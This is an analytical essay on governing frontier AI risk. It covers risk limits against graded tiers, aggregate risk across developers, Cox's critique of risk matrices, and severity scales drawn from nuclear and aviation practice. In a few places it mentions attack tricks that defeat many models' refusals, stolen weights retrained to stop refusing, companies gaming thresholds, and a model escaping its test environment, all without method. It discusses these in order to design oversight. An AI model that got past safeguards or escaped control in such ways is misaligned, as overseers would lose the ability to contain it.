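Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000, and analysts estimate one model's risk at 0.99 in 10,000 and another's at 1.01. The company releases the first and withholds the second, although the difference is much smaller than the likely error in either estimate. A defender of the single limit can reply that release is a yes-or-no decision, so any rule will separate some pair of similar models. But when release depends on one limit, a company just above it has a strong reason to lower its estimate.

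*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* proposes a softer limit while risk estimates remain unreliable. Crossing it could require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, but would not settle the decision. This treats similar models more alike but loses some of the benefit of precommitment, because the board can still decide that a bad result is good enough.

A company also has little reason to find out how far below the line its model is. Google dealt with this by adding an earlier warning level, a sensible precaution that gives it two lines instead of one. Newman and colleagues describe how Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the warning level for cyberattacks in 2025, and how Google then sped up its work on safeguards because a later version might reach the main threshold.

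The pressure to move a line is greatest when a model is close to it. A promise to stop is easy to make while every model is far below the limit, but harder to keep once a company has a finished product, waiting customers and a rival about to release something similar. Newman and colleagues insist that companies' response plans "need to include saying no". Anterola and colleagues argue that a common floor would help, because a company with strict limits would no longer face competitors with much weaker ones. Politicians and companies would still lobby a regulator to move the floor, but the regulator would not lose sales by refusing.

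### Fischhoff's objection

A deeper objection is that nobody accepts a risk by itself. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a study for the NRC, concluded that people choose between options, each with its own risks and benefits, so there is "no single all-purpose number" for the risk a society accepts. Fischhoff later gave the example of a driver who may take an extra risk to pass a slow car, but may also lower the risk of a trip home by waiting until well after the bars close. The driver accepts different levels of risk because the benefits and drawbacks differ.

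A single line can favour the worse option because it ignores benefits. Suppose one model has a 2-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people, which is 200 expected deaths a year, but its medical discoveries save 5,000 lives a year. Another model has a 0.5-in-10,000 yearly chance of the same disaster, or 50 expected deaths a year, and only writes advertisements. A yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 would block the first model and permit the second.

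Fischhoff proposed that a technology is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. He did not want regulators simply to add up lives saved and lost, because that can approve a technology that makes a few people miserable as long as others gain more. He compared a worker who chooses to live beside a plant for the cheap housing with a child whose parents can't afford to move away. Both face the same risk, but only the worker gets something for it.

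Applied literally to AI, this test could be stricter than any numerical limit, since a model would fail if even one person bore some of the risk and gained nothing. Fischhoff accepted that regulators can't interview everyone, and suggested they find out in general what trade-offs most people would accept.

Defenders of a line can allow for benefits by setting a higher limit where the benefits are greater, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests. This is difficult for a general-purpose model, because the same model may help with both cancer research and advertising. Defenders can also reply that a refusal need not be permanent. If the developer can release a safer version in six months, society loses only six months of benefits, though in the medical example that is still 2,500 lives.

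Fischhoff's objection succeeds against using one number for every technology, but it is weaker against a limit on catastrophe. Most of the people who might die in an AI-assisted pandemic never chose the risk and may benefit little from the model. A limit protects them by ruling out any calculation in which other people's gains outweigh their deaths.

### Ten systems under one limit

Suppose ten companies each release a system with a 9-in-100,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster, and the limit for each system is 1 in 10,000. All ten pass. If the systems are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is:

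1 − (1 − 0.00009)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0009

The companies' combined risk is about 9 in 10,000 per year, which is nine times the limit for any one of them, and about 2.7% over 30 years. Society therefore bears a risk that it would have refused from a single company, even though every company has kept to the rule.

AI systems are not fully independent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) lists failures that could affect many of them at once, including tricks that defeat the safeguards of many models and flaws in the software that most AI agents use to connect to other tools. If the ten systems always failed together, the yearly chance of any disaster would be only 9 in 100,000, but ten disasters would happen at once. The expected number of disasters is 0.0009 per year whether the systems fail together or independently. Agents from different companies may also interact in harmful ways that no company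 included in its own estimate, which would make the total higher.

American satellite regulators have already encountered the accumulation problem. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires each commercial satellite to have a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring or killing someone with falling debris. The FAA's *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023) projected that if 12 planned satellite networks grew as expected, debris from satellites and the rockets that launch them would injure or kill 0.6 people per year by 2035, or about one person every two years. Six thousand re-entries a year, each exactly at the limit, would produce that total.

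SpaceX, whose Starlink launches accounted for more than 85% of the projected risk, rejected the figure. It said its satellites burn up completely and that the analysis relied on a 23-year-old study of satellites with a different design, according to AVweb's *SpaceX Denies Public at Risk from Starlink Debris*. The FAA agreed that the increase would be minimal if no debris survived. No regulator had set a limit on the total risk when the FAA reported in September 2023. When the FCC asked for views, companies with large networks tended to prefer a limit for each satellite, while others preferred a limit on the total.

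### Who should hold the total?

A developer can limit the total risk from its own models. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes risk tolerance as a "budget" that a company divides among its models' capabilities. For example, a company that wants a model to be excellent at coding might allot more of the budget to cyberattack risk and less to other risks. But if ten companies each have a budget, their combined risk still has no limit, just as with ten systems that each have their own limit. Letting companies take one another into account could make this worse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if the baseline includes the risk expected from competitors' future systems, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

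Insurers could monitor the total risk, since they would have to pay for the losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers requiring the few leading developers to insure against specific catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. It warns that the largest companies would in effect insure themselves if the law let them use insurers they own. A shared insurance pool would avoid this and have a reason to study failures that could affect several developers at once. However, a pool prices risk without necessarily capping it, and no insurer can compensate the victims of human extinction.

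A regulator is best placed to enforce a limit on the total risk from all systems, because it can refuse the eleventh system even if that system is as safe as the first ten. American space regulators already combine some risks. They used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast), and now set one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined.

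Dividing a total among companies is harder. If the regulator wants the ten AI systems together to stay within 1 in 10,000, each can have only about 1 in 100,000, a ninth of its present risk. Equal shares would have to shrink whenever another company arrived. If the regulator allocated the total first come, first served, the first system, at 9 in 100,000, would use up 90% of it, and every developer would have a reason to rush. The FAA raised the same questions about satellites, and also asked whether to use a rolling average over several years. For AI, permits that expire after a year or two would let the regulator divide the total again as systems and estimates change.

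No national regulator controls every system that could harm people in its country. The FAA has no authority over satellites that foreign companies launch from abroad, and an American AI regulator would have the same difficulty with a model that a Chinese company develops and runs in China. The governments of the countries with leading developers would have to agree on a limit for total risk and divide it. Until they do, a national regulator could assume that foreign systems already use part of that limit and set stricter limits for the companies it does control.

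## What speaks for graded tiers, and how do they mislead?

A limit on risk, whether it covers one system or all of them together, determines which systems to refuse, but not how much protection the permitted ones need. Graded tiers can specify that protection, but organisations often assign tiers with a risk matrix, which can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

### Protection in proportion to risk

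Caputo and colleagues make the fullest argument for tiers in AI in a memo written after the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. They base their tiers on expected harm.

One reason for tiers is that safeguards are often expensive and stop people from using AI as they want. Suppose a developer has one model that writes advertisements and another that can find flaws in banking software, and both fall below the limit for unacceptable risk. A tiered rule can require identity checks for users of the second model but not the first.

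Tiers also give developers advance warning if they check a model's tier often enough. Caputo and colleagues want developers to forecast the tier before training, based on the planned data and computing power, and then to test the model during training, after training and after release. If the forecast puts a model in a high tier, the developer has time to prepare safeguards, including protection against theft, which has to start when training does. A model can also move up a tier after release without anyone changing it, for instance when someone discovers a new way to get past its refusals.

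This warning is most useful if danger grows gradually. Caputo and colleagues expect this in cybersecurity, where they think attackers will use AI against weak systems before they can break into strong ones, and victims will report many of the attacks. But progress can be abrupt, as it was between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. A model that improves this fast could skip a tier before anyone has prepared the safeguards for it.

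A third benefit is that common tiers would make it easier for a regulator to tell whose model is more dangerous and whose safeguards work better. Caputo and colleagues also want governments to see the total risk that society is accepting from all developers. Tiers alone can't show this, because the labels can't be added together, so a regulator would need the estimates behind them. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) quotes an ISO standard that lists this problem among the limitations of matrices, noting that nobody can define how many low risks equal a medium one.

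### Who chooses the safeguards?

Caputo and colleagues describe two ways of tying safeguards to tiers. One is a risk budget, which lets the company pick any combination of safeguards that brings the risk down to an acceptable level. They give the example of a technique that makes a model refuse harmful requests more often. Using arbitrary figures, they suppose that it costs $500,000 and cuts the dangerous help users can extract by 10%.

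The voice assistant from the fraud example had a 4% yearly chance of adding at least $100 million to fraud losses. Suppose a lower tier starts below 3%, and each new refusal technique costs $500,000 and cuts the remaining chance by a tenth. Three techniques would lower the chance to 2.9% (4% × 0.9³) for $1.5 million. Identity checks on customers would lower it to 2.8% for $2 million. Either option would reach the lower tier, so the company can choose the refusal techniques and save $500,000, and an outside auditor can check its figures. This freedom to choose also rewards anyone who invents a cheaper safeguard.

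The alternative is for a regulator to prescribe measures for every system in a tier, whatever they cost. Caputo and colleagues give the example of physical and computer security against theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and that anyone needs to run it. Such security is a good candidate for a fixed rule because a thief who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, so money spent on refusals can't make up for poor security.

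The risk budget depends on knowing how well each safeguard works. If one trick defeats all three refusal techniques, the company has spent $1.5 million and the risk is still close to 4%. In the expert survey by Schuett and colleagues, participants agreed on average that it is still unclear which safeguards are adequate for which capabilities (1.13 on the scale from −2 to 2). A regulator has the same difficulty, and its list of measures can go out of date.

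Caputo and colleagues leave the choice open and call it partly political. Aviation regulators combine the two approaches. Manufacturers can meet the probability limits with any design, but they must also satisfy the single-failure rule, however low the calculated probability of failure. The same mix would probably suit AI, with a regulator prescribing the few measures that all the others depend on and companies choosing the rest. Neither approach helps with an extremely capable model whose safeguards attackers can remove. Caputo and colleagues would keep such a model in the unacceptable tier until the developer has safeguards that withstand attack.

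### How many limits do experts want?

Schuett and colleagues asked their 166 experts several questions about the number of limits. (Three of the survey's authors also worked on the memo about tiers, so the two are not fully independent.)

| Proposal | Average score |
|---|---|
| A limit above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Different limits for different kinds of harm | 1.22 |
| A level below which risk is broadly acceptable | 0.91 |
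| ALARP between the two | 0.90 |
| More than two tiers of risk thresholds | 0.50 |
| Two tiers, one for unacceptable and one for broadly acceptable risk | 0.02 |
| A single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |

The experts' answers look inconsistent. They supported an upper limit, a lower limit and ALARP in between, which together make up HSE's three-region scheme. But they were neutral on having two tiers of thresholds, which describes the same two limits. They also wanted "a" threshold for unacceptable risk but rejected "a single" one.

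The wording probably explains much of this. Many who rejected "a single" limit may only have wanted separate limits for different harms, a proposal that averaged 1.22. The word "tiers" is also ambiguous, because two limits create three regions, and a supporter of HSE's scheme who counted the regions as tiers would have chosen "more than two tiers". The score of 0.50 is therefore weak evidence that experts want four or five levels.

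Participants also disagreed about two tiers, which the average of 0.02 doesn't show. About 24% were neutral and 9% didn't know, so more than half took a side, and the two sides roughly balanced. Several participants commented that the best number of tiers depends on the context.

Experts were just as divided on what should happen when a system exceeds a risk threshold. One survey statement was that, because risk estimates are unreliable, crossing a threshold should not be part of a strict rule such as a ban on deployment. The average response was 0.00. The statement includes a reason, so a participant who opposed strict rules for a different reason might have disagreed with it.

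Participants agreed much more strongly that a company should examine such a system further before deploying it (1.49). They also supported stopping more strongly when the reason was a model's capabilities rather than a risk estimate. Agreement averaged 1.27 for pausing development when a model crosses a red line, and 0.83 for pausing when it crosses a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. Many seem to want the limit on "unacceptable" risk to serve as a warning, a weaker role than its name suggests.

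The survey has several limits. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people, of whom 44% took part, and only about 115 to 120 answered each question on the number of thresholds. About a fifth worked in the private sector. Schuett and colleagues never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that the survey may have implied they were. Participants answered in autumn 2024, before Anthropic or OpenAI had applied their higher safeguard levels to a model. Their answers are good evidence that a single threshold would meet opposition among experts, but they can't show that tiers prevent more harm.

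### A smaller risk with a higher rating

Assigning a system to a tier requires combining the likelihood of a harm with its severity, often with a risk matrix. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that the result can be wrong even when both inputs are right.

The simplest matrix has two rows and two columns. Suppose a company scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and counts anything above 0.5 as high. It rates a risk "high" if both scores are high, "medium" if one is, and "low" if neither is. Two risks might then come out as follows:

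| | Likelihood | Severity | Rating | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.6 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.09 |
| Risk B | 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.14 |

Risk B has over 50% more expected harm, but a manager who follows the ratings will deal with risk A first.

This reversal can affect every pair of risks that the matrix rates differently. Suppose likelihood and severity add up to 0.75 for every risk the company faces, as they do for these two, so that likelier harms are always milder. A risk is then "low" only if its severity is between 0.25 and 0.5, where the product of likelihood and severity is at least 0.125. All other risks are "medium", and their products are below 0.125. Every "medium" risk is therefore smaller than every "low" one. Flipping a coin would put about half of these pairs in the right order, but the matrix gets them all wrong. Cox called matrices "worse than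 useless" in such cases.

The problem arises when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, which Vatanpour and colleagues expect in many, if not most, uses of a risk matrix. Organisations have usually already dealt with hazards that are both frequent and severe, leaving those that are frequent but mild or rare but severe. AI developers face a similar mix, from daily factual mistakes by their models to a biological attack that may never happen.

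### Why a finer grid doesn't solve it

Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post explaining Cox's proof, gives the geometric reason for these errors. On a graph of likelihood against severity, points with the same expected harm form a downward-sloping curve. The edges of a matrix's cells are horizontal and vertical, so they can't follow that curve. Smaller cells reduce the errors but don't remove them.

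Cox therefore set a modest requirement that every risk in the top category, usually coloured red, be larger than every risk in the bottom one, usually green. No matrix with only two colours can meet it. Suppose a company uses the same two-by-two grid to make a yes-or-no decision, refusing a risk only if both scores are high. It would refuse a risk with a likelihood and severity of 0.51 each, whose product is 0.26, but accept one with a likelihood of 0.49 and a severity of 0.99, whose product is nearly twice as large at 0.49.

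A matrix needs at least one intermediate colour to pass the test, because a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. This is a reason to have a middle tier in a matrix, but it doesn't apply to a company that compares expected harm directly with a single limit.

Cox added two further conditions. As risk rises gradually, its rating should pass through a middle colour between green and red, and equal risks should get equal ratings as far as a grid allows. With three colours, only one three-by-three matrix meets all the conditions. Every cell with the lowest likelihood or the lowest severity is green, the cell where both are highest is red, and the other three are yellow.

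These conditions require a green rating for any harm in the lowest likelihood row, even the most severe. ICAO's aviation matrix breaks this rule by never rating a catastrophic outcome better than "tolerable". ICAO's choice is easy to defend. Cox's result assumes that severity has a maximum and that risk is exactly likelihood times severity. Many people would reject the second assumption for human extinction, and a green rating could discourage a developer from reducing the risk further.

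### How a blowout came last

The oil industry uses risk matrices widely. *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2014) reviewed 30 petroleum-engineering papers that promoted matrices as a best practice. All 30 broke at least one of Cox's rules. In eight, a yellow cell could contain a larger expected loss than any red cell.

They also examined a published drilling example with three possible outcomes. Its analysts ranked each outcome's likelihood and cost on six-point scales. The table below shows the scores from multiplying the two ranks, which is a common method. The last column shows the results if 1 is the worst rank instead of 6.

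| Outcome | Cost | Chance | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | $1–5 million | 40% | 5 × 4 = 20 (top priority) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) |
| Trouble controlling the well | $5–20 million | 10% | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (last) |
| Blowout | Over $20 million | 5% | 2 × 6 = 12 (last) | 5 × 1 = 5 (top priority) |

Reversing the direction of the scoring moves the blowout from last place to first, although nothing about the well has changed. Ranks show only an order, so multiplying them gives a number with no fixed meaning. According to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a petroleum-industry summary of the research, five of the 30 papers treated low scores as worse and the rest did the opposite.

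The top cost category also has no upper limit, so it groups a $21 million accident with a $50 billion one, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout. A blowout costing $250 million with a 5% chance of happening has an expected loss of $12.5 million, while the expected loss from the fluid loss can't exceed $2 million (40% of $5 million). Cox uses the term "range compression" for giving very different risks the same rating. He found that, partly for this reason, a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

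Open-ended categories are also common in AI policy. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers both an incident that seriously injures 51 people and one that kills millions.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on real data about 12 infections that Canadians could catch from blood transfusions. As Cox had predicted, the "low" category was very broad, with the largest risk about 1,000 times the smallest. But every "medium" infection was a larger risk than every "low" one. They produced a reversal only by adding invented infections that fitted the pattern in the data. They concluded that the fault was real but had limited practical scope, at least for these data. The test was fairly easy, because blood services had already reduced the worst risks and much of the matrix was empty.

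### In defence of matrices

Julian Talbot (2018), a risk-management practitioner, argues that the discussion a matrix provokes is sometimes more useful than the rating. A matrix can also keep a workshop focused and draw managers' attention to the most serious risks. In a reply to critics of matrices, Talbot accepts most of their findings. He objects, though, that they study poorly defined matrices without the information people put into them, so their work doesn't show how matrices perform in real use.

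The blood data give this reply some support, but Thomas and colleagues knew of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, and it is reasonable to expect one for a tool this popular. They conceded in a footnote that a matrix may be better than nothing, since any method that gets people to discuss risks will help, but that is a low standard for deciding whether to release an AI model.

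*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) found that matrices do not always communicate risk better than text. In two online experiments, 2,699 people saw either a matrix or a short paragraph with the same information and answered questions about imaginary flood risks.

The experiments took as their model the UK government's National Risk Register, in which each category of likelihood is about five times as high as the one before. People understood the matrix better when the labels were 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 than when they were 1 to 5. AI companies' tiers have evenly spaced names such as ASL-2 and ASL-3, which don't show how much more dangerous the next level is. The participants were members of the public, but experts make similar mistakes. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey in which 93% of ecologists correctly read ordinary graphs but only 56%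 correctly read graphs with logarithmic scales, where equal distances stand for equal multiples.

Another argument for graded tiers is transparency. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, notes that a matrix makes it easy to see what an assessor did, though not necessarily why. It also cites research in which different people rated the same hazards very differently, and recommends defining each level of the result clearly, preferably with numbers.

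The best remedy for reversals is to calculate the risk before assigning a colour. Vatanpour and colleagues describe how drinking-water planners in Alberta, Canada, score frequency and consequence numerically, then use the product to place each hazard in the matrix. A larger product then can't get a lower rating, although the rating is only as accurate as the scores. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. The NRC already bases its colours for faults at nuclear plants on a calculated probability.

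Tiers based directly on expected harm, as Caputo and colleagues define them, therefore avoid Cox's reversal. Very different risks can still fall in the same tier, and companies still want to stay under the tier boundaries.

### Just under a boundary

With three refusal techniques, which its maker bought, the voice assistant has a 2.9% risk and falls in the lower tier. A fourth technique would cost $500,000 and cut the risk to 2.6%. It would reduce expected fraud losses by at least $290,000 a year, so the public would gain more than the technique's cost within two years. But the company would get no credit, because the assistant would stay in the same tier. A rival at 3.1% might pay millions to remove the 0.1 points that keep it out of the lower tier. Every additional tier creates another boundary with this effect.

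A company can also move below a boundary on paper without reducing the risk. The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey agreed that companies may play down risks to stay below thresholds, intentionally or not (1.44). They also agreed that thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being good once people treat it as a target (1.20). In the public consultation that accompanied the survey, some respondents singled out limits on training computation as easy to game.

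Splitting a risk can also lower its rating. Suppose the company lists fraud in each of five languages as a separate risk, each with a 0.8% chance of $100 million in losses. The matrix from the fraud example puts a likelihood below 1% in a lower category than 4%. All five risks could then be rated "low", although the chance of at least one such loss is still about 4%.

A single line creates the same temptations, and usually stronger ones. If a model would earn $500 million, the company loses all of it when the model lands on the wrong side of the line. With tiers, landing one tier higher might cost the company $20 million in extra safeguards. Tiers create temptation at more boundaries, but it is weaker at most of them. At the boundary of the top tier, where the response is refusal, the temptation is as strong as with a single line.

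Safety margins move these boundaries but don't remove them. An ALARP duty inside each tier is more effective because it still applies just under a boundary. Under such a duty, the voice assistant's maker would have to buy the fourth technique. To prevent splitting, a regulator could define the list of risks itself, so that fraud counts as one risk regardless of how many languages criminals use.

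## Can one severity scale cover every AI harm?

A regulator that writes its own list of risks still has to decide how to compare them. Suppose it is reviewing three systems. Criminals could use a voice assistant to steal $100 million, a hiring program could wrongly reject 5,000 applicants because of their age, and a biology model could help someone start an outbreak that kills 30 people. A single severity scale would have to rank these harms, even though dollars, rejections and deaths have no shared unit.

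Manipulation and loss of human control are even harder to place on a severity scale. A voter manipulated by a chatbot may never find out, and it's unclear how to measure what the voter lost. Loss of control could mean anything from a program that keeps running for an hour after a shutdown command to human extinction. Caputo and colleagues say this range of outcomes is why the severity of loss of control is so difficult to estimate.

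Some harms may not add up across people. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a worker suffering painful electric shocks while trapped in a television transmitter room. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thought they should interrupt it however large the audience, because no single viewer loses anything comparable to what the worker suffers. A scale that sums small annoyances would rate the interruption as the worse harm if the audience were large enough. Societies do let builders face a small risk of death so that crowds can enjoy a stadium, so Scanlon's point applies best to serious harm that someone is certain to suffer.

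A designer has three main options:

- Convert every harm to one unit, such as dollars.
- Define each level of a common scale separately for each kind of harm, so that level 3 means a certain number of deaths or a certain sum of money.
- Keep a separate scale and a separate limit for each kind of harm.

Experts surveyed in 2024 supported separate limits, but a company still needs some way to compare risks when deciding which to reduce first.

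### Converting harms to money

Governments already convert deaths to money when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation uses a "value of a statistical life" of $13.7 million in 2024 prices. The figure comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one death on average. The department counts an injury it classes as "serious" as 10.5% of a death, or about $1.4 million.

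California's SB 53 allows the same comparison because its definition of catastrophe has two thresholds, 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in property damage. If legislators considered these outcomes equally bad, they valued each casualty at $20 million ($1 billion ÷ 50). The law counts a serious injury the same as a death, so the comparison with the department's values depends on how many of the 50 people die.

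| Casualties | Worth at the Transportation Department's values |
|---|---|
| 50 deaths | $685 million |
| 25 deaths and 25 serious injuries | $378 million |
| 50 serious injuries | $72 million |

By the department's values, SB 53 therefore sets a lower threshold for harm to people than for harm to property. The property threshold is about 1.5 times as high if everyone dies ($20 million against $13.7 million per person), and about 14 times as high if everyone survives with serious injuries.

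The first version of New York's RAISE Act set 100 deaths beside the same $1 billion as California, which implies $10 million per death, half of California's figure. OpenAI's definition of "severe" harm sets the death or grave injury of thousands of people beside hundreds of billions of dollars, which implies roughly $100 million per person. People probably chose the round numbers in each pair separately, so the ratios don't show that Californian legislators put a price on life.

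SB 53 also doesn't add the two kinds of harm together. An incident that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property is below both limits. If the law measured both harms in dollars, at $20 million per death, the incident would be covered, because the total would be $1.7 billion, well over the dollar limit.

The calculation is still a useful check on consistency. If one company's limits imply $10 million per death and another's imply $100 million, at least one should have to explain its choice. But the check works only for harms that have a believable price.

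Financial losses often don't capture how bad discrimination is. Suppose each of the 5,000 rejected applicants had a 1% chance of getting a job worth $50,000 more to them than their next-best option. They lost an average of $500 each, or $2.5 million in total, which is a fortieth of what the voice assistant's victims lost. Few people would conclude that the discrimination was a fortieth as bad, because part of the wrong is that the employer treated the applicants as inferior, regardless of how much money they lost.

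### What one nuclear scale does with different harms

The International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) uses separate definitions instead of a common unit. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced it in 1990 so that governments could quickly tell the public how serious an event was. It has seven levels, each meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below.

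Officials rate an event separately on harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers that contain radiation inside a plant, and failure of "defence in depth", the layers of safeguards meant to prevent an accident. The highest of the three ratings becomes the event's level.

As a result, very different events can share a level. In 1979, part of the reactor core at Three Mile Island melted, but little radiation escaped, and nobody has traced a death to it. In 1987, scrap collectors in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took apart a radiation source from an abandoned clinic, and four people died. Both accidents are at level 5, Three Mile Island because of the damage inside the plant and Goiânia because of the deaths. The scale's designers had to judge that these outcomes belong at the same level, because they could not settle it by measurement.

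The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) limits how far some criteria can raise a rating. Failed safeguards alone can't take an event above level 3, and damage inside a plant can't take it above level 5, so a near miss never outranks a disaster. An AI scale could set similar limits. A model that escaped its test environment but did no harm would then get a serious rating, but not the highest one.

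The top level of INES has caused the most argument. Japan provisionally rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4, then raised it to 5 after a week and to 7, the same as Chernobyl, after a month. Critics objected that the shared rating made Fukushima look as bad as Chernobyl. Two Japanese agencies estimated Fukushima's release at the equivalent of 370,000 and 630,000 terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131, compared with about 5.2 million at Chernobyl. Chernobyl also killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, while nobody at Fukushima died of acute radiation sickness.

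The rating was correct under the rules, because level 7 begins at "several tens of thousands" of terabecquerels and has no upper limit. If level 7 started at 50,000 and the scale continued in tenfold steps, level 8 would start at 500,000 and level 9 at 5 million. Chernobyl would be at level 9 and Fukushima at 7 or 8, depending on the estimate. The geophysicist David Smythe proposed replacing INES with an open-ended scale like those for earthquakes.

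An open-ended scale based only on the size of the release would have separated the two accidents, but it could not have sensibly placed Three Mile Island's ruined core or the deaths in Goiânia. A scale can cover one kind of harm precisely or several roughly, and INES covers several because its main purpose is to inform the public. Rough equivalence between different kinds of harm matters more when a level determines whether a company may launch a product.

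### Six harm levels for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to AI. It adapts the methods that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate accident risks, and defines six levels of harm. Each level has a minimum number of deaths, a minimum amount of damage and examples of other harms. The fourth column below shows the damage divided by the deaths.

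| Level | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | $10 million | A plane crash, a $500 million scam |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | $10 million | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million | The Iraq War, Brexit |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $10 million | The Second World War |
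| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | $0.8 million | A third world war |

Wisakanto and colleagues set the number of deaths for each level first and then looked for equivalent amounts of other harms, so their scale is partly a conversion at $10 million per death. At most levels, they count about 300 people out of work for a year or more as equal to one death, which works out to roughly $33,000 per person.

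Two entries in the table look like misprints. Level 4 lists a loss of $40 billion where the pattern suggests $400 billion, and the number of people out of work falls from 12 million at level 4 to 15,000 at level 5. Both are easy to correct, but an assessor who used the table as printed would put a $50 billion loss at the same level as 40,000 deaths.

A better explanation for the low figure at level 6 is that money can't measure a catastrophe that large, because there isn't enough of it to lose. At $10 million each, 500 million deaths would come to $5,000 trillion, about ten times all the private wealth in the world. Any scale that converts deaths to dollars will have this problem near the top.

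Each level also covers a wider range than the one before. The upper limits for deaths come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (each the sum of the two before it), starting with 21. The first three limits are 21, 21 × 34 = 714 and 714 × 55 = 39,270, all of which the table rounds. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this pattern because harm from AI can grow as it spreads through connected systems. The pattern lets six levels cover the range from one death to the loss of much of humanity, but level 5 alone runs from 3.5 million deaths to 500 million.

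An assessor combines the harm level with a likelihood band to get an overall risk level from 0 to 9. The voice assistant's $100 million in added losses is a level 1 harm, and a 4% chance of it gives risk level 4. An attack that kills 80,000 people is a level 4 harm, and a 1-in-200,000 chance of it also gives risk level 4. If each death is valued at $10 million, both risks have an expected harm of $4 million (0.04 × $100 million, and 80,000 ÷ 200,000 × $10 million). The scale is therefore consistent here, though many people would still worry more about the attack.

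The levels for unquantified harms depend on analogies. "Significant riots and violence in several cities" is level 2, and a rapid collapse of ice sheets is level 4. Brexit is at the same level as the Iraq War, a comparison that people in Britain and Iraq would probably dispute. The table has no row for discrimination or privacy, although Wisakanto and colleagues list privacy and autonomy among the areas where AI can cause harm.

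Caputo and colleagues suggest another way to define severity tiers when numbers don't work. Assessors would describe a harmful scenario in full and make that the top tier, with partial versions of it in lower tiers. For manipulation, the top tier might be an AI-run campaign that changes the result of a national election, and a lower tier might be a campaign that reaches many voters but changes few votes. This gives each harm its own usable scale, but it doesn't establish that the top tier for manipulation is as bad as the top tier for biological weapons.

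### Whether raters agree

A scale is useful only if different people would rate the same harm similarly. The best evidence that they can comes from health research. For the Global Burden of Disease study, researchers asked about 30,000 people in several countries to compare pairs of imaginary patients with different conditions and choose the healthier one. In the results, published in 2012, each survey's answers had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the combined answers, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75.

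This is good evidence that people broadly agree about the severity of very different illnesses. But the comparisons were only about a person's health, and each description fit into a few sentences. People would probably agree less when comparing a manipulated voter with a fraud victim. Research on risk matrices found that people's ratings can differ widely even for ordinary hazards.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker avoids some of these differences by using a language model to rate the severity of reported incidents separately for different kinds of harm. One model can apply the same instructions to thousands of reports more consistently than any team of volunteers could. The ratings can still be inaccurate, because a model that underrates psychological harm will probably do so in every report, and because news stories often leave out how badly someone was hurt.

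*AI Harmonics* (2025) only requires raters to rank the groups affected by AI incidents by how severe the harm to each can be, not to state how much worse one is than the next. The method combines this ranking with the number of recorded incidents to measure how concentrated each kind of harm is. People can agree on a ranking more easily than on exact values. But a ranking can't show whether ten moderate harms are worse than one severe harm, which is often what a decision-maker needs to know.

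### Why rights resist a scale

The EU's AI Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and defines all of them as a combination of probability and severity. Many legal scholars think this definition doesn't fit rights. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) argues that rights are often "hardly comparable", and that nobody should balance human dignity against other rights. If that is correct, putting a violation of dignity at the same level of a scale as a $7 billion loss is a mistake about what dignity is.

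Rights also depend on one another. Suppose a welfare agency's AI wrongly cuts off a claimant's benefits, and another program rejects the appeal without a human reading it. An assessor who scores the two programs separately might rate each error as moderate, even though together they leave the claimant with no income and no remedy.

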